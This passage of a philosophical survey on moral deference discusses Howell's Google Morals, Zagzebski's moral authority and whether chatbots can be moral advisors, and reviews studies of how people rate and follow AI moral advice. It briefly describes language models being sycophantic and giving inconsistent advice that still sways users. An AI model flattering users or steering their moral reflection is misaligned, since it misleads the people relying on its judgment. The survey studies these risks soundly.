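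Suppose Eleanor has always been sure that her neighbour is wrong to kick his dog. Her friend says, "A pig feels it just as much as the dog does." Eleanor at once connects this with what she thinks about the dog, and she can now explain what is wrong with some farms and work out what to ask about how eggs are produced. Boyd would want to call the friend's testimony a source of this understanding, not just a cause of it, as a smack on the head might be. That seems fair, because her understanding depends on what her friend said and on its being true.

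But this kind of testimony does little to defend deference, because Eleanor takes her friend's word about what pigs feel and draws the moral conclusion herself. Boyd recognises the difference and leaves open whether purely deferential moral testimony is a problem. His argument is most useful for the many conversations that combine deference with testimony of this kind. Lewis describes Eric and Sarah, who agree that capital punishment deters murderers and that it sometimes kills innocent people, but disagree about which consideration matters more. Eric thinks Sarah is better at weighing them and adopts her view. He defers about the weighing but can explain nearly everything else about the question.

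Sliwa and Hills also disagree about how much a speaker can convey. As Croce explains their dispute, Sliwa thinks that Emily understands plagiarism better than Peter simply because she knows more. She knows what intellectual property is, how plagiarism differs from copyright infringement, and which other explanations of its wrongness fail. If she told Peter enough of this, perhaps over several conversations, he would understand it too. Croce objects that a person can collect many facts without seeing how they fit together. A patient may learn from her doctor why acid reflux can make asthma worse and still not understand the explanation. Croce agrees with Hills that understanding requires a grasp of how the reasons fit together, but he argues that testimony can convey it.

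In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much. Someone who has cared for a dying parent may become better at judging what a patient needs to hear without becoming better at explaining her judgments. On Sliwa's account, understanding depends less on giving reasons, but it is no easier to pass on in a sentence, since Eleanor's friend can't tell her what it is like to have worked on a pig farm.

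### Google Morals

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, tries to separate doubts about people who defer from doubts about their advisers. He relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines an app called Google Morals, which correctly answers any moral question. Someone weighing a steak against the suffering of an animal could ask it what to do. Users who know the app is reliable don't need to worry about whether their adviser is wise, honest or unbiased, but Howell thinks there would still be something wrong with relying on it.

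If that reaction is sound, the trouble with moral deference can't just be that good advisers are hard to find. On the truth justification, a person who knew that Google Morals was reliable would have an excellent reason to believe its answers. But readers may not really imagine knowing this, and their distrust of apps may affect their reaction. Another of Howell's examples avoids this problem because it has no adviser. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should believe it again. But if he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt that belief just because he once held it, even if he has no particular reason to think he was less reliable then.

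Howell agrees with Hills that people who defer often lack understanding, but he doesn't think this fully explains what is wrong with deferring. He describes Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google Morals whether needless pain is bad, and once he learns that it is, he can explain and apply the answer as well as anyone. Alastair reasons carefully from strong intuitions but makes a subtle mistake and reaches a false conclusion. Alastair lacks understanding, since nobody can understand why something false is true, yet it is Urkel who seems to have the defect that people find in those who defer. Ursula reliably does the right thing and feels as she should, and she is admirable even though she can't explain her actions and leaves the theory to others.

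Howell's explanation is that moral beliefs taken from others are isolated from a person's character. He thinks of a virtue as a stable disposition in which actions, feelings and beliefs support one another. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to give, and doesn't resent it afterwards. Google Morals supplies only the belief, so a psychopath could learn from the app that suffering is bad and remain unmoved, just as someone who takes a critic's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may still be bored by it. The belief may also be isolated from the person's other beliefs. Someone who learns that abortion in early pregnancy is permissible, but not why, may not know what follows about infanticide, or notice that the new belief conflicts with an old one.

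This also helps explain why moral deference seems worse than deference about directions. Feeling nothing about the quickest route to Boston is not a character flaw. Even skill doesn't require the right feelings. Howell says that Serena Williams apparently prefers shopping to playing tennis and is no less skilled for it, but that someone who would rather shop than save a drowning child lacks virtue, even if she swims well.

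Howell criticises the person who defers, not her decision to defer, and he accepts that she should often do so because she might otherwise do something wrong. He also denies that she must then act for the wrong reasons. In his example, Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells it because lying is wrong, and she can act on that fact however she learned it. Hills could reply that Sally still doesn't act on whatever makes lying wrong, such as the harm it does to trust.

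Howell thinks that a person who takes a moral belief from someone else is unlikely to get the right feelings and motives with it, and that deferring can even hold back the development of her virtues. But the feelings and motives may come later. If Eleanor gives up meat on her friend's word, after a year the smell of roast lamb may upset her, and she may start to notice how the animals on her uncle's farm behave when the lorry arrives. Aristotle thought that people become generous by doing generous things. If he was right, a person who acts on borrowed beliefs may develop the character that Howell thinks she lacks, and would be less likely to do so if she kept acting on a mistaken view of her own.

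### Taking an emotion on authority

Zagzebski advocates moral authority, but she shares some of these worries. According to Alex and colleagues' summary of chapter 8 of her book, she thinks testimony is a poor model for most moral learning because it doesn't motivate people or give them understanding. In her work on exemplars, she makes a comparison much like Howell's. A navigation system may be the most efficient way for a driver to cross a city, but it doesn't give her the understanding of the city's layout that a map would. Similarly, a manual of moral instructions could guide people's decisions without helping them understand morality as a whole.

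The complaint about motivation needs some qualification. If Eleanor already wants to avoid doing wrong, learning that eating meat is wrong will give her a motive to stop. But she may find this general wish easy to ignore when she is hungry and someone has cooked lamb. Pity for the animal would give her a further motive, but her friend's assertion may not make her feel pity.

Zagzebski thinks that emotions ground moral judgments. Eleanor's friend can tell her that a farm treats its pigs cruelly and point out how much they resemble a dog that Eleanor would pity. But Eleanor can accept all this and still feel nothing. Zagzebski therefore proposes that a person who gets a moral belief from someone else takes an emotion on authority, and that her own emotion then grounds the belief.

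This makes sense if some people's emotions are better guides than others'. Zagzebski holds that an emotion can fit its object or fail to, as when someone is terrified of a harmless spider. Her argument for deferring to others' beliefs can then be extended to their feelings. If Eleanor conscientiously judges that her friend's feelings about animals are more likely than her own to fit, she has a reason to let them guide hers. Suppose they get stuck behind a lorry full of pigs, and the friend stops talking and looks distressed. Eleanor looks at the pigs again, more carefully, and begins to feel pity herself. She now believes that something is wrong with how people treat pigs, and her pity makes her want to do something about it.

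An emotion might also help a true belief last. If the slaveholder went to an auction with his minister and came to share the minister's horror, his belief that slavery was wrong might last longer than the few months he had predicted. But emotions can support false beliefs just as well. The woman whose elders taught her to obey her brothers probably also learned from them to feel ashamed when she disobeyed. People pick up feelings from those around them without first judging whose feelings fit, so they may find it harder to be conscientious about adopting emotions than about accepting assertions.

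The proposal is also hard to combine with Zagzebski's two justifications for deferring, which justify taking beliefs on authority. If every moral belief had to rest on an emotion, nobody could take one on authority without first feeling something, so Eleanor could not simply believe her friend. The proposal is more plausible as an account of how people usually learn about morality. Eleanor could then have a justified belief on her friend's word alone, but without the emotion that normally accompanies such a belief and makes it matter to her.

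Sreenivasan gives feelings a different role. He thinks deferring to people with a particular virtue about what that virtue requires is easier to justify than moral deference in general. In *Moral Deference and the Proto-authority of Affect*, he argues that deferring to such a person's feelings is sometimes the best way to find out what to do. Her emotional response to the situation has what he calls "proto-authority", which is part of what gives her advice its authority. Gina, the model of generosity, might feel uneasy at the thought of paying for a poor cousin's hotel before she can say what is wrong with the idea. If her feelings about generosity are reliable, her unease is a reason for the man who asks her to take her advice, even if he doesn't feel uneasy himself.

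Sreenivasan's view therefore still concerns moral testimony. Gina tells the man what generosity requires, he believes her, and her feelings help explain why he should. Zagzebski's proposal doesn't require anyone to assert anything. Eleanor's friend said nothing about the pigs and might not have known Eleanor was watching.

Whether Eleanor is still deferring depends on the basis of her belief. Suppose she later learns that her friend was upset about a text message and hadn't noticed the pigs. If Eleanor still pities the pigs and trusts that pity, her friend only drew her attention to something she can now appreciate for herself. If she concludes that her pity was probably misplaced, she had been relying on her friend to tell her which feelings fit. She would have been taking an emotion on authority, in a sense that resembles deference, only in this second case.

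If Eleanor came to share her friend's pity, that would answer much of Howell's objection, because her belief would no longer be isolated from her feelings and motives. It would do less to satisfy Hills, because Eleanor might feel sorry for the pigs and still be unable to explain why eating them is wrong or say whether eating fish is wrong too. Croce argues that Zagzebski has to decide whether a virtuous person must be able to give such explanations, and that her exemplarism fits better with the view that a virtuous person need not be able to. On that view, Ursula could be an exemplar.

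### Moral reasons against believing the truth

Hills and Howell allow that testimony can provide moral knowledge, so they don't need to deny that it is evidence. But some pessimists go further and say that Eleanor shouldn't believe her friend even if she has every reason to think her friend is right. Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) argue in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* that this position undermines itself.

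They imagine Gillian, who has spent years as first mate on pleasure cruises and is now shipwrecked on an island whose inhabitants are at war. An islander approaches. She can escape safely if she shoots him with a harpoon gun, but he may mean her no harm. She wants to do what is right but has no idea what that is and no time to think. She can take one of three devices with her. Two would show her what a moral expert believes about each situation she meets. The third holds a pill that would speed up her thinking, so that she immediately reached the conclusions she would otherwise reach after long reflection. Gillian isn't a moral expert, so those conclusions are less likely to be true than an expert's.

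A pessimist who objects to all deference has to recommend the pill, since it lets Gillian do her own thinking. But an expert's belief is better evidence of what she should do. If all reasons for belief are evidence, as many philosophers think, Gillian has no reason to prefer her own conclusion. The pessimist must therefore say that there are also moral reasons for belief, which can outweigh the evidence. One such reason might be that a good person would form her own moral beliefs.

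But if moral reasons can count for or against a belief, the risk to the man on the beach counts too. Gillian is more likely to shoot an innocent man if she is wrong about whether she may. This gives her a strong moral reason to believe the expert, which seems much more important than her reason to think for herself. Reisner and Van Weelden allow that there may always be some reason against deferring, which other reasons can outweigh, but they find that weaker claim uninteresting.

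A pessimist can avoid part of the puzzle by treating the reasons against deferring as reasons to act, not to withhold belief. Eleanor ought to visit a farm, read about the question, or talk to people who disagree with her friend, but she can do all this while believing that her friend is probably right. Howell avoids the puzzle more completely, because he says only that it would be better to be someone who didn't need to look up the answer on Google Morals, not that anyone should reject a true answer from it.

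### Which limits bear on justification

A missing motive doesn't make a belief less justified. A smoker who believes her doctor's warning about cigarettes has just as good a reason to believe it when she lights another one. If Eleanor goes on eating lamb after her friend persuades her that it is wrong, she may be weak-willed, but her belief is as well supported as before. The same is true if she feels no pity for the lamb, though that counts against her character. If Hills is right, her lack of understanding may also reduce the credit she deserves if she does refuse the lamb.

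Understanding makes some difference to justification, but it affects what Eleanor can do with her belief more than whether she may hold it. She can be justified in thinking that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. But if she then concludes that eating oysters is wrong, she needs a further reason, because her friend's reason may have been that animals suffer, and oysters may not. She is also less likely to notice if her friend has made a mistake. Someone who understands the argument about suffering can see that it depends on how farmers treat their animals, so she knows to reconsider if her uncle's farm turns out to be different, while Eleanor would have to go back and ask her friend.

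These limits affect the reflection justification more directly, because Eleanor may find it hard to keep a belief that she can't explain and doesn't feel strongly about. When her uncle gives her three reasons to think his animals have good lives, she can answer only that her friend disagrees. The truth justification is less vulnerable, since her uncle's arguments may be bad even if she can't answer them. But if she wants him to give up his farm, she owes him a better answer than her friend's opinion, even if that opinion is enough to justify her own belief.

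## Whether a machine can be a moral authority

Suppose Eleanor asks a chatbot, instead of her friend, her question about meat, and it answers that eating meat is wrong. Philosophers call a system used this way an artificial moral advisor. Zagzebski's views seem to support different answers about whether such a system can be a moral authority. She counts navigation systems as authorities, but she also agrees with McMyler that authority between persons has a further dimension, and she calls trust between the authority and the person who obeys essential to its proper operation.

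### Instruments and persons

A GPS system doesn't care whether the driver arrives. If it is an authority for her, it is because she will reach her destination more reliably by following its directions than by choosing her own route. By the same standard, a chatbot could be a moral authority for Eleanor, despite being a machine, if she would be right about moral questions more often by believing its answers than by thinking for herself.

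But a driver soon finds out if the directions are bad, and she chooses the destination herself. Eleanor could use a chatbot in a similar way if she decided for herself that needless suffering is wrong and asked only which farms cause it. That would be impure deference. In pure moral deference, she would ask the chatbot what is wrong, which is like a driver asking where she ought to go.

McMyler doubts that instruments have authority. On his account, a speaker shares responsibility for her hearer's belief, and only agents can do that, so a driver who follows a GPS system into a river can't pass any of the blame to it. He mentions that an instrument might have a kind of authority derived from its designers. This fits a navigation system, whose makers can check where the roads are, better than it fits a chatbot, whose makers may never have considered Eleanor's question and may disagree about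 the answer.

If Eleanor's friend turns out to be wrong about meat, Eleanor can ask her to account for what she said. When a chatbot is wrong, Eleanor may have a complaint against the company, but nobody who asked for her trust has let her down. That is a loss, but it doesn't make the chatbot's answer less likely to be true.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's lack of responsibility also affects whether its output can justify a belief. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that making a claim is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim, accepting what follows from it and behaving accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, so he has produced the sentence without really making the claim.

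Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment. Most writers on the ethics of AI deny that anyone can hold a machine responsible. Sparrow and Flenady think machines can't be held responsible because they lack the expressive faces and bodies that let people tell remorse from a pretence of it, but their argument doesn't depend on this explanation. They conclude that machines can't assert anything and that their outputs give no one a reason for belief unless a human being vouches for the machine. A person who vouches for it can't escape criticism by replying that the machine gave that answer, which may help to excuse her but doesn't justify the claim.

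Brandom also describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. He denies that the parrot is making a claim, but he allows that a listener who knows about its training can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks. They accept that people can form beliefs based on the outputs if they have observed that the outputs are reliable, and they add that those people are responsible for forming the beliefs.

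The testimony gap therefore affects the authority of assertions but not the kind of authority that Zagzebski finds in a navigation system. A colleague who reads the general's diary learns from her beliefs although she has asserted nothing to him. Similarly, even if the chatbot had asserted and believed nothing, Eleanor could infer that eating meat is probably wrong if she had good evidence that its moral answers were usually true, though she would in effect be vouching for it herself.

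Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that current AI systems have no genuine mental states and so can't literally testify. He reports that Rico Hauswald has revised the concept of epistemic authority so that AI systems can qualify. Bell prefers to leave the concept alone and work out when people should rely on these systems by treating them as if they were human testifiers. This lets Eleanor ask whether the chatbot is reliable without first settling whether it has a mind. But she has to remember that the comparison fails in places. For instance, Zagzebski's presumption that people are sincere doesn't extend to a system that has no thoughts to report.

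The testimony gap is also harder to close for moral answers than for temperatures. A manufacturer can vouch for a thermometer because she has compared it with other thermometers. Sparrow and Flenady say that a person may be entitled to vouch for a system she can't explain if she has seen it work reliably and her peers respect her judgment. To vouch for a moral advisor in this way, she would have to decide which of its answers were right. Eleanor would then be relying on that person's moral judgment as well as on the machine.

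*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that some decisions about a person's life or liberty would be unjust if a machine made them, even if human experts agreed that the decisions were correct. On this view, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent who owns the decision. Such an agent could still learn from a machine. For example, a judge could conclude from a system's output that her intended sentence was too harsh, then pass a lighter one and answer for it. It is less clear that she would own the decision if the output were her only defence of it.

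### Artificial epistemic authorities

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, such as those that find cancers in scans, in some cases more accurately than doctors. For Lange, this authority depends on the system actually being in a much better position than the user to answer a certain kind of question and being able to help her answer it. He then considers whether the system's output should replace the user's own reasons, as Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief should. The idea is appealing because such systems don't get tired and some have excellent records.

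Lange rejects the idea because he thinks the usual objections to preemption are even stronger when the authority is a machine. A human expert may overlook something a layperson knows, but people impressed by a machine's record are more likely to assume that it has taken everything into account. People in a corrupt community may be unable to see the faults of their authorities, and this is worse if a system also selects what they read and its answers never express doubt. A doctor who defers to a bare verdict gives up her own reasoning and gets none in return. This last point applies less to chatbots, which readily produce arguments. Those arguments may have little to do with how the chatbot reached its answer, but Eleanor can still assess them.

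Lange proposes that users treat the output as a contributory reason, one that they weigh together with their own. He turns this into a rule. A user should withhold or reconsider her deference if:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees; or
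- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise the user should defer to the system. In an ordinary case the system's verdict therefore settles the question, which makes the rule closer to limited preemption than Lange suggests. The main difference is that the user keeps looking for signs of trouble. Lange thinks this monitoring will help experts keep their skills and gives them a reason to supervise machines even if they care only about the truth. He also thinks few current systems meet his standards.

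Lange's examples come from medicine, finance and engineering, and Eleanor would have difficulty applying his rule to the chatbot's answer about meat. Nobody has validated the system on questions like hers, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. Professional philosophers divide almost evenly over meat, so if any of them are as reliable as the chatbot, some comparably reliable judge disagrees with it. She may also know things that it doesn't, such as how her uncle treats his animals. The rule would let her defer more readily about whether it is wrong to set fire to a cat for fun, which she can already answer without help.

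Some questions fall between these extremes. Tom and Sara, for instance, could ask a chatbot whether it would be fair to expect his parents to pay more for the wedding. People agree about many similar cases, so Tom and Sara could check whether the chatbot answers those sensibly. If it does, they would have a reason to count its answer as one more opinion, much as they would count that of a sensible acquaintance who had never met their families.

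### Grounds for thinking a machine judges better

To satisfy the truth justification with Keren's amendment, Eleanor must conscientiously judge that the machine is good at moral questions and better at them than she is. She starts with less reason to trust it than she had to trust her friend. Zagzebski's argument for giving other people some initial trust relies on their being like us. A chatbot is not like Eleanor in the same way, so the argument gives her no reason to trust it before she has evidence that it is reliable. The epistemic egoist requires such evidence before trusting anyone, and this requirement seems reasonable when the adviser is a machine.

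Eleanor might reply that the system learned from what people have written, so in trusting it she is indirectly trusting them. This is partly right, but people have written many careless and cruel things as well as wise ones, and she would still need some reason to think that training had favoured the wise ones.

She could also look for a track record, as Enoch did when he noticed how often he came round to his colleague's view. But Bell points out that language models can be sycophantic, tending to flatter users or agree with them. If the chatbot's answers move towards Eleanor's opinions, their agreement with her later judgment is poor evidence that they were right. She can test for this by asking about meat in two separate conversations, once as a livestock farmer and once as a vegan. Opposite answers would show that the system is unreliable on this question, unless something about the two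 speakers justifies the difference, but matching answers could still be wrong.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A machine might have this ability without feeling remorse or taking responsibility. But anyone testing for it must choose the principles and decide what they require in difficult cases. A high score would mainly show that the machine's answers agree with the testers', which is a good reason to defer to it only if the testers have good moral judgment.

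Sherman's method of looking for bad judges is easier to apply. Lange mentions that AI systems work without social or economic pressures, and a chatbot does have no financial interest of its own. But the company that trains it has customers to keep and may prefer answers that offend as few of them as possible. The chatbot's answer to whether that company treats its workers fairly deserves the same suspicion as the uncle's opinion about meat.

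A machine may still have advantages. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, note that it could process more of the relevant information than a person can, make people aware of their biases, and offer ways of looking at a moral problem that nobody had thought of. They compare this last possibility with the board game Go, in which professional players improved after seeing how computers played. The comparison is limited, because ethics has no equivalent of winning games to show whether a surprising idea is a good one.

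The truth justification is most plausible when a person has a particular reason to distrust her own judgment. Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing the new girl or bullying her, and her loyalty to them may bias her. A chatbot has no such loyalty, so if she describes what happened and it calls this bullying, she has some reason to believe it. But its answer is based only on what she types. If loyalty makes her leave out the expression on the girl's face, the answer will reflect her bias, so a classmate who was in the room would be a better person to ask.

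### Advice that shapes the reflection it must survive

The reflection justification relies on Eleanor's own later reflection. With her friend, she would do most of that reflection after the friend had gone home. But she can take every new doubt to the chatbot, and it may produce a persuasive answer each time.

Suppose that when she reflects on her own, 90% of the true moral beliefs she has taken from others survive, and 30% of the false ones do. If she starts out 50% confident in a belief, its survival should raise her confidence to 75%. Now suppose that after she starts discussing all her doubts with the chatbot, 95% of the true beliefs survive and 90% of the false ones do. Survival should then raise her confidence only to about 51%. She can predict more safely that a belief will last, but she can infer almost nothing from its survival about whether it is true.

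On this justification, a system could seem to gain authority just by being persuasive. The elders who taught the girl to obey her brothers had a similar advantage, but training her took years, and other people could see it happening. A chatbot can respond privately to each person's doubts.

Zagzebski can answer, as she did about the father who couldn't believe that his son was dead, that a conscientious person would give no weight to a belief's surviving this kind of reflection. This answer works if Eleanor knows how much the chatbot influences her. If she doesn't, she is more like the father, who thinks he is weighing each letter fairly. To learn anything from her reflection, she would have to do some of it away from the chatbot, for example by talking to people who don't use it.

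Some proposed advisors would have the opposite effect. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen describe a system that bases its recommendations on a ranking of values the user enters. She would probably still endorse its advice on reflection, because none of it would challenge what she already cared about. A slaveholder in 1840 could have used such a system to run his plantation in keeping with his principles. In a related proposal by Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini, moral experts would program limits into the system to exclude immoral advice. Those limits might have stopped the slaveholder, but only if the experts of his day had opposed slavery.

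### Which objections change

The objection that there are no moral truths applies to a machine much as it does to the friend, since neither can find truths that don't exist. If morality depends on people's attitudes, the machine might even be a better authority than the friend. A system that had processed ten years of Eleanor's messages could provide a good deal of information about her attitudes, and one trained on much of her culture's writing could do the same for the culture's.

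The objection that no one is a moral superior changes more when the adviser is a machine. The principle that all human beings are moral equals doesn't cover machines, so it doesn't rule out an artificial judge that is better than we are. But part of the reply to the objection doesn't apply to machines either. Eleanor may come to trust a friend because she has admired how the friend lives, whereas a chatbot has no life of its own for her to admire.

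The chatbot's makers also choose much of the material it learns from and which of its answers to encourage. Everyone's moral views depend partly on upbringing, as Cottingham's worry about historical accident implies, but the friend's parents didn't design her opinions for strangers to use, and she has had years to reject what they taught her. When Eleanor relies on the chatbot, she may be relying on the values of people she has never heard of. Coady's warning that people can have power without wisdom applies to them too, since they may have got their positions through skill at engineering or fundraising.

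The autonomy objection is weaker in one respect when the authority is a machine. If the problem is submitting to someone else's will, a driver who follows a GPS does nothing troubling, and perhaps Eleanor doesn't either. But this is less reassuring if the system carries out its makers' intentions. The objection is also stronger when many people rely on the same system, because they then make the same mistakes instead of different ones.

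Suppose a thousand managers like Nadia each answer the same 100 moral questions about their residents, and each gets 20 wrong, independently of the others. Together they make 20,000 wrong decisions, but about 800 of them are right on any one question, so they could discover most of their mistakes by comparing answers. If they all follow a system that gets only 10 questions wrong, they make half as many wrong decisions, but they are all wrong on the same 10 questions and can't discover those mistakes by comparing answers. Real managers share some errors, which reduces the contrast without removing it. Fileva's duty to take part in collective moral thinking therefore matters more when millions of people consult one machine than when Eleanor consults one friend.

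An essay from Forethought considers a much larger step, handing important moral decisions over to AI. It discusses the worries that this would help someone seize power, make one set of values permanent, or work less well than combining human and machine judgment. The example of the managers gives some support to combining them. If each manager recorded her own verdict before looking at the system's, they would still have the evidence they needed to notice when it was wrong.

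### Machines that pronounce and machines that ask

The managers can do this only while they remain able to judge for themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for losing this ability through lack of practice. Landes and colleagues compare it to losing one's sense of direction by constantly using GPS maps. They think the moral loss is worse, because map reading is valuable only for getting somewhere, whereas moral skill is part of good character. If the machine stopped working, someone who had always followed its advice would be no better at judging than before.

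They therefore distinguish authority machines, which give verdicts for users to accept, from inspiration machines, which prompt users to think. The difference is like that between telling someone it is raining and pointing to the window. Inspiration doesn't require a reliable source. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a mistake. Since she checks the mistake for herself, it doesn't matter that he knew nothing about it. A machine that worked like this would largely avoid the testimony gap, because its users would not take its word for anything.

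Landes and colleagues class systems that would make people's moral decisions for them as authority machines, along with systems that apply values the user has entered. They favour a "Socratic" design by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers that would ask users for their reasons, correct factual errors and point out contradictions, without starting from a fixed set of values. They also support iSAGE, a proposed language model that would analyse a person's past decisions to help her see what she values and how that has changed.

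They acknowledge that an inspiration machine would be hard to build, because users have to take its output seriously enough to think about it but not so seriously that they just accept it. A question can also imply a verdict, as when someone asks whether you are sure you want the steak. Even sincere questions can steer people. Eleanor will probably become more doubtful about eating meat if a system asks her why a pig should matter less than a dog, and she may become less doubtful if it asks whether a lion does wrong by eating a zebra. The choice of questions can reflect the makers' values as much as a verdict can, and she may find those values harder to notice in the questions.

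The case for inspiration machines also depends on what people want from a moral advisor. Landes and colleagues want it to improve users' moral motivation, and say consequences matter less from that point of view. They don't show that a belief from a reliable authority machine would be unjustified. If the old man's daughter is on the telephone, Nadia needs to know whether to tell her that he is ill, and questions about Nadia's reasons may not help in time. If Nadia had good reason to think a system was more reliable than she is, Enoch's argument about risk would favour asking it for an answer. Socratic questioning seems better suited to Eleanor, who can take her time thinking about meat.

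Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raise a related worry, that AI will erode phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. Yang (2026), in *Why Artificial Moral Agents Need Not Undermine Phronesis*, argues that even more advanced machines need not do this. According to Yang, a sufficiently advanced machine could deliberate flexibly about means and ends, but it would still lack the moral perception needed to notice what matters in a particular situation, so it couldn't be a proper target of praise or blame. Yang concludes that people have a decisive incentive to keep the final say, because they can't pass responsibility to the machine. They could let it do tedious work, spend more time on difficult judgments, and learn from cases in which they and the machine disagree.

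Nadia could learn from a machine in this way, just as she could from Owen by writing down her verdict before asking for his. But responsibility is a weaker incentive than Yang suggests. Landes and colleagues mention that people have filed legal briefs written by language models without checking them, although lawyers are answerable for what they file. It is also hard to know which work is merely tedious. If a machine summarised every resident's file, Nadia would have more time to think about the old man's request. But she might not read the nurse's note that he cries after his daughter's visits, and Yang thinks machines can't notice things like that for her.

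## How people respond to moral advice from machines

People already ask chatbots moral questions, and psychologists have begun to test how people respond to the answers. Their experiments measure how good people think the advice is, whether it changes their minds and, in a few cases, whether they weighed the machine's reasons or just took its word.

### How people rate the advice

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 answer twenty of the same questions. They used only questions published after the model's release in March 2023, so Appiah's answers could not have been in its training data. They showed the model one of his replies so that its style would resemble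 his. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. None of them knew which answers came from the model.

Some raters scored one answer at a time for usefulness from 1 to 7, and their scores for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. Others saw both answers to a question and picked GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to tell this apart from an even split.

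Dillion and colleagues had reported a similar result in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). Laypeople rated moral advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of people. They also preferred it to Appiah's advice. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of Appiah's columns in that study may have appeared before GPT-4o's training ended, so the model may have been trained on them. This weakens the comparison, although copying Appiah would not by itself explain how the model outscored him.

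*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared short passages by GPT-4 and by undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course about why some act was or wasn't wrong. The study adapted Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In this version, 286 American adults read ten pairs of passages without knowing that GPT-4 had written one in each pair. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then revealed that a machine had written half the passages, participants identified GPT-4's more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore failed the original form of the test, possibly because its passages seemed too good.

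### Why a high rating is not evidence of accuracy

In one of these pairs, a man holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student and GPT-4 both call this wrong, so a reader who prefers GPT-4's passage can't be doing so because its verdict is more accurate. She may think its explanation is better, or she may simply like its phrasing, which includes "safety and personal autonomy" where the student mentions a hard-working person.

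When two pieces of advice reach different verdicts, raters must use their own moral judgment to decide which is better. If slaveholders in 1840 had rated two letters advising a neighbour about a runaway slave, they would probably have given a higher score to the one that recommended sending the man back. A high rating shows that advice fits the raters' existing beliefs and the way they like to be addressed. It is evidence that the advice is right only to the extent that the raters are good moral judges. Including ethics experts among the raters helps only a little, since studies of professional ethicists suggest that their training improves their judgment only slightly.

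Ratings also can't reveal mistakes that the machine shares with its raters. Such mistakes are likely, since a language model learns from writing by people much like the raters. The model is like the apprentice Daniel after he had picked up Ruth's blind spots, with his work now being marked by someone who shares them.

*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes evidence from health care that people are more willing to follow a machine's ethical recommendations when it seems intelligent, and that its voice can affect how intelligent it seems. A well-spoken friend has the same advantage, but Eleanor has known her friend for years and can discount it.

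### What people say about trusting machines

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. The first group read dilemmas from the column without any advice, and 72.6% preferred to hear from a human expert rather than ChatGPT. The second group read both answers, labeled by author, and 53.2% preferred the human's. The third group read the answers without labels, and 46.3% preferred the human's. Meincke and colleagues conclude that much of the resistance to machine advice disappears when people see how good it is. Some of the drop may instead come from the groups answering different questions. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful, and someone could find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person.

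Myers and Everett found that people trust a human moral advisor more than an artificial one even when the two give identical advice (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, 2025). People's distrust of the artificial advisor therefore can't just be a dislike of its advice.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students to choose a chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest as their guide in each of 30 situations. Students chose an adult most often (35% of the time) and a chatbot next (28%). They favoured chatbots for facts and people for social and moral questions. Students who trusted other people less were more likely to choose the chatbot. The sample was small and included only psychology and nursing students, so this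 is only a hint. But if people do turn to machines because they distrust other people, they make the mistake that Keren described in the case of Al and Sue, since a good reason to distrust a priest doesn't show that a chatbot is reliable.

### Whether people defer or weigh the reasons

People can say they distrust an advisor and still follow its advice. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel and colleagues found that people who read ChatGPT's advice about trolley cases moved their judgments towards whatever it recommended. ChatGPT was not a reliable guide here, because it gave opposite answers to the same question. But the experiment doesn't show whether people took ChatGPT's word or found its arguments convincing.

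*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain that used everyday dilemmas rather than trolley problems. In one dilemma, a woman has agreed to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200 and then discovers that she could get $300 for it online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice in favour of keeping the promise and four in favour of taking the better offer.

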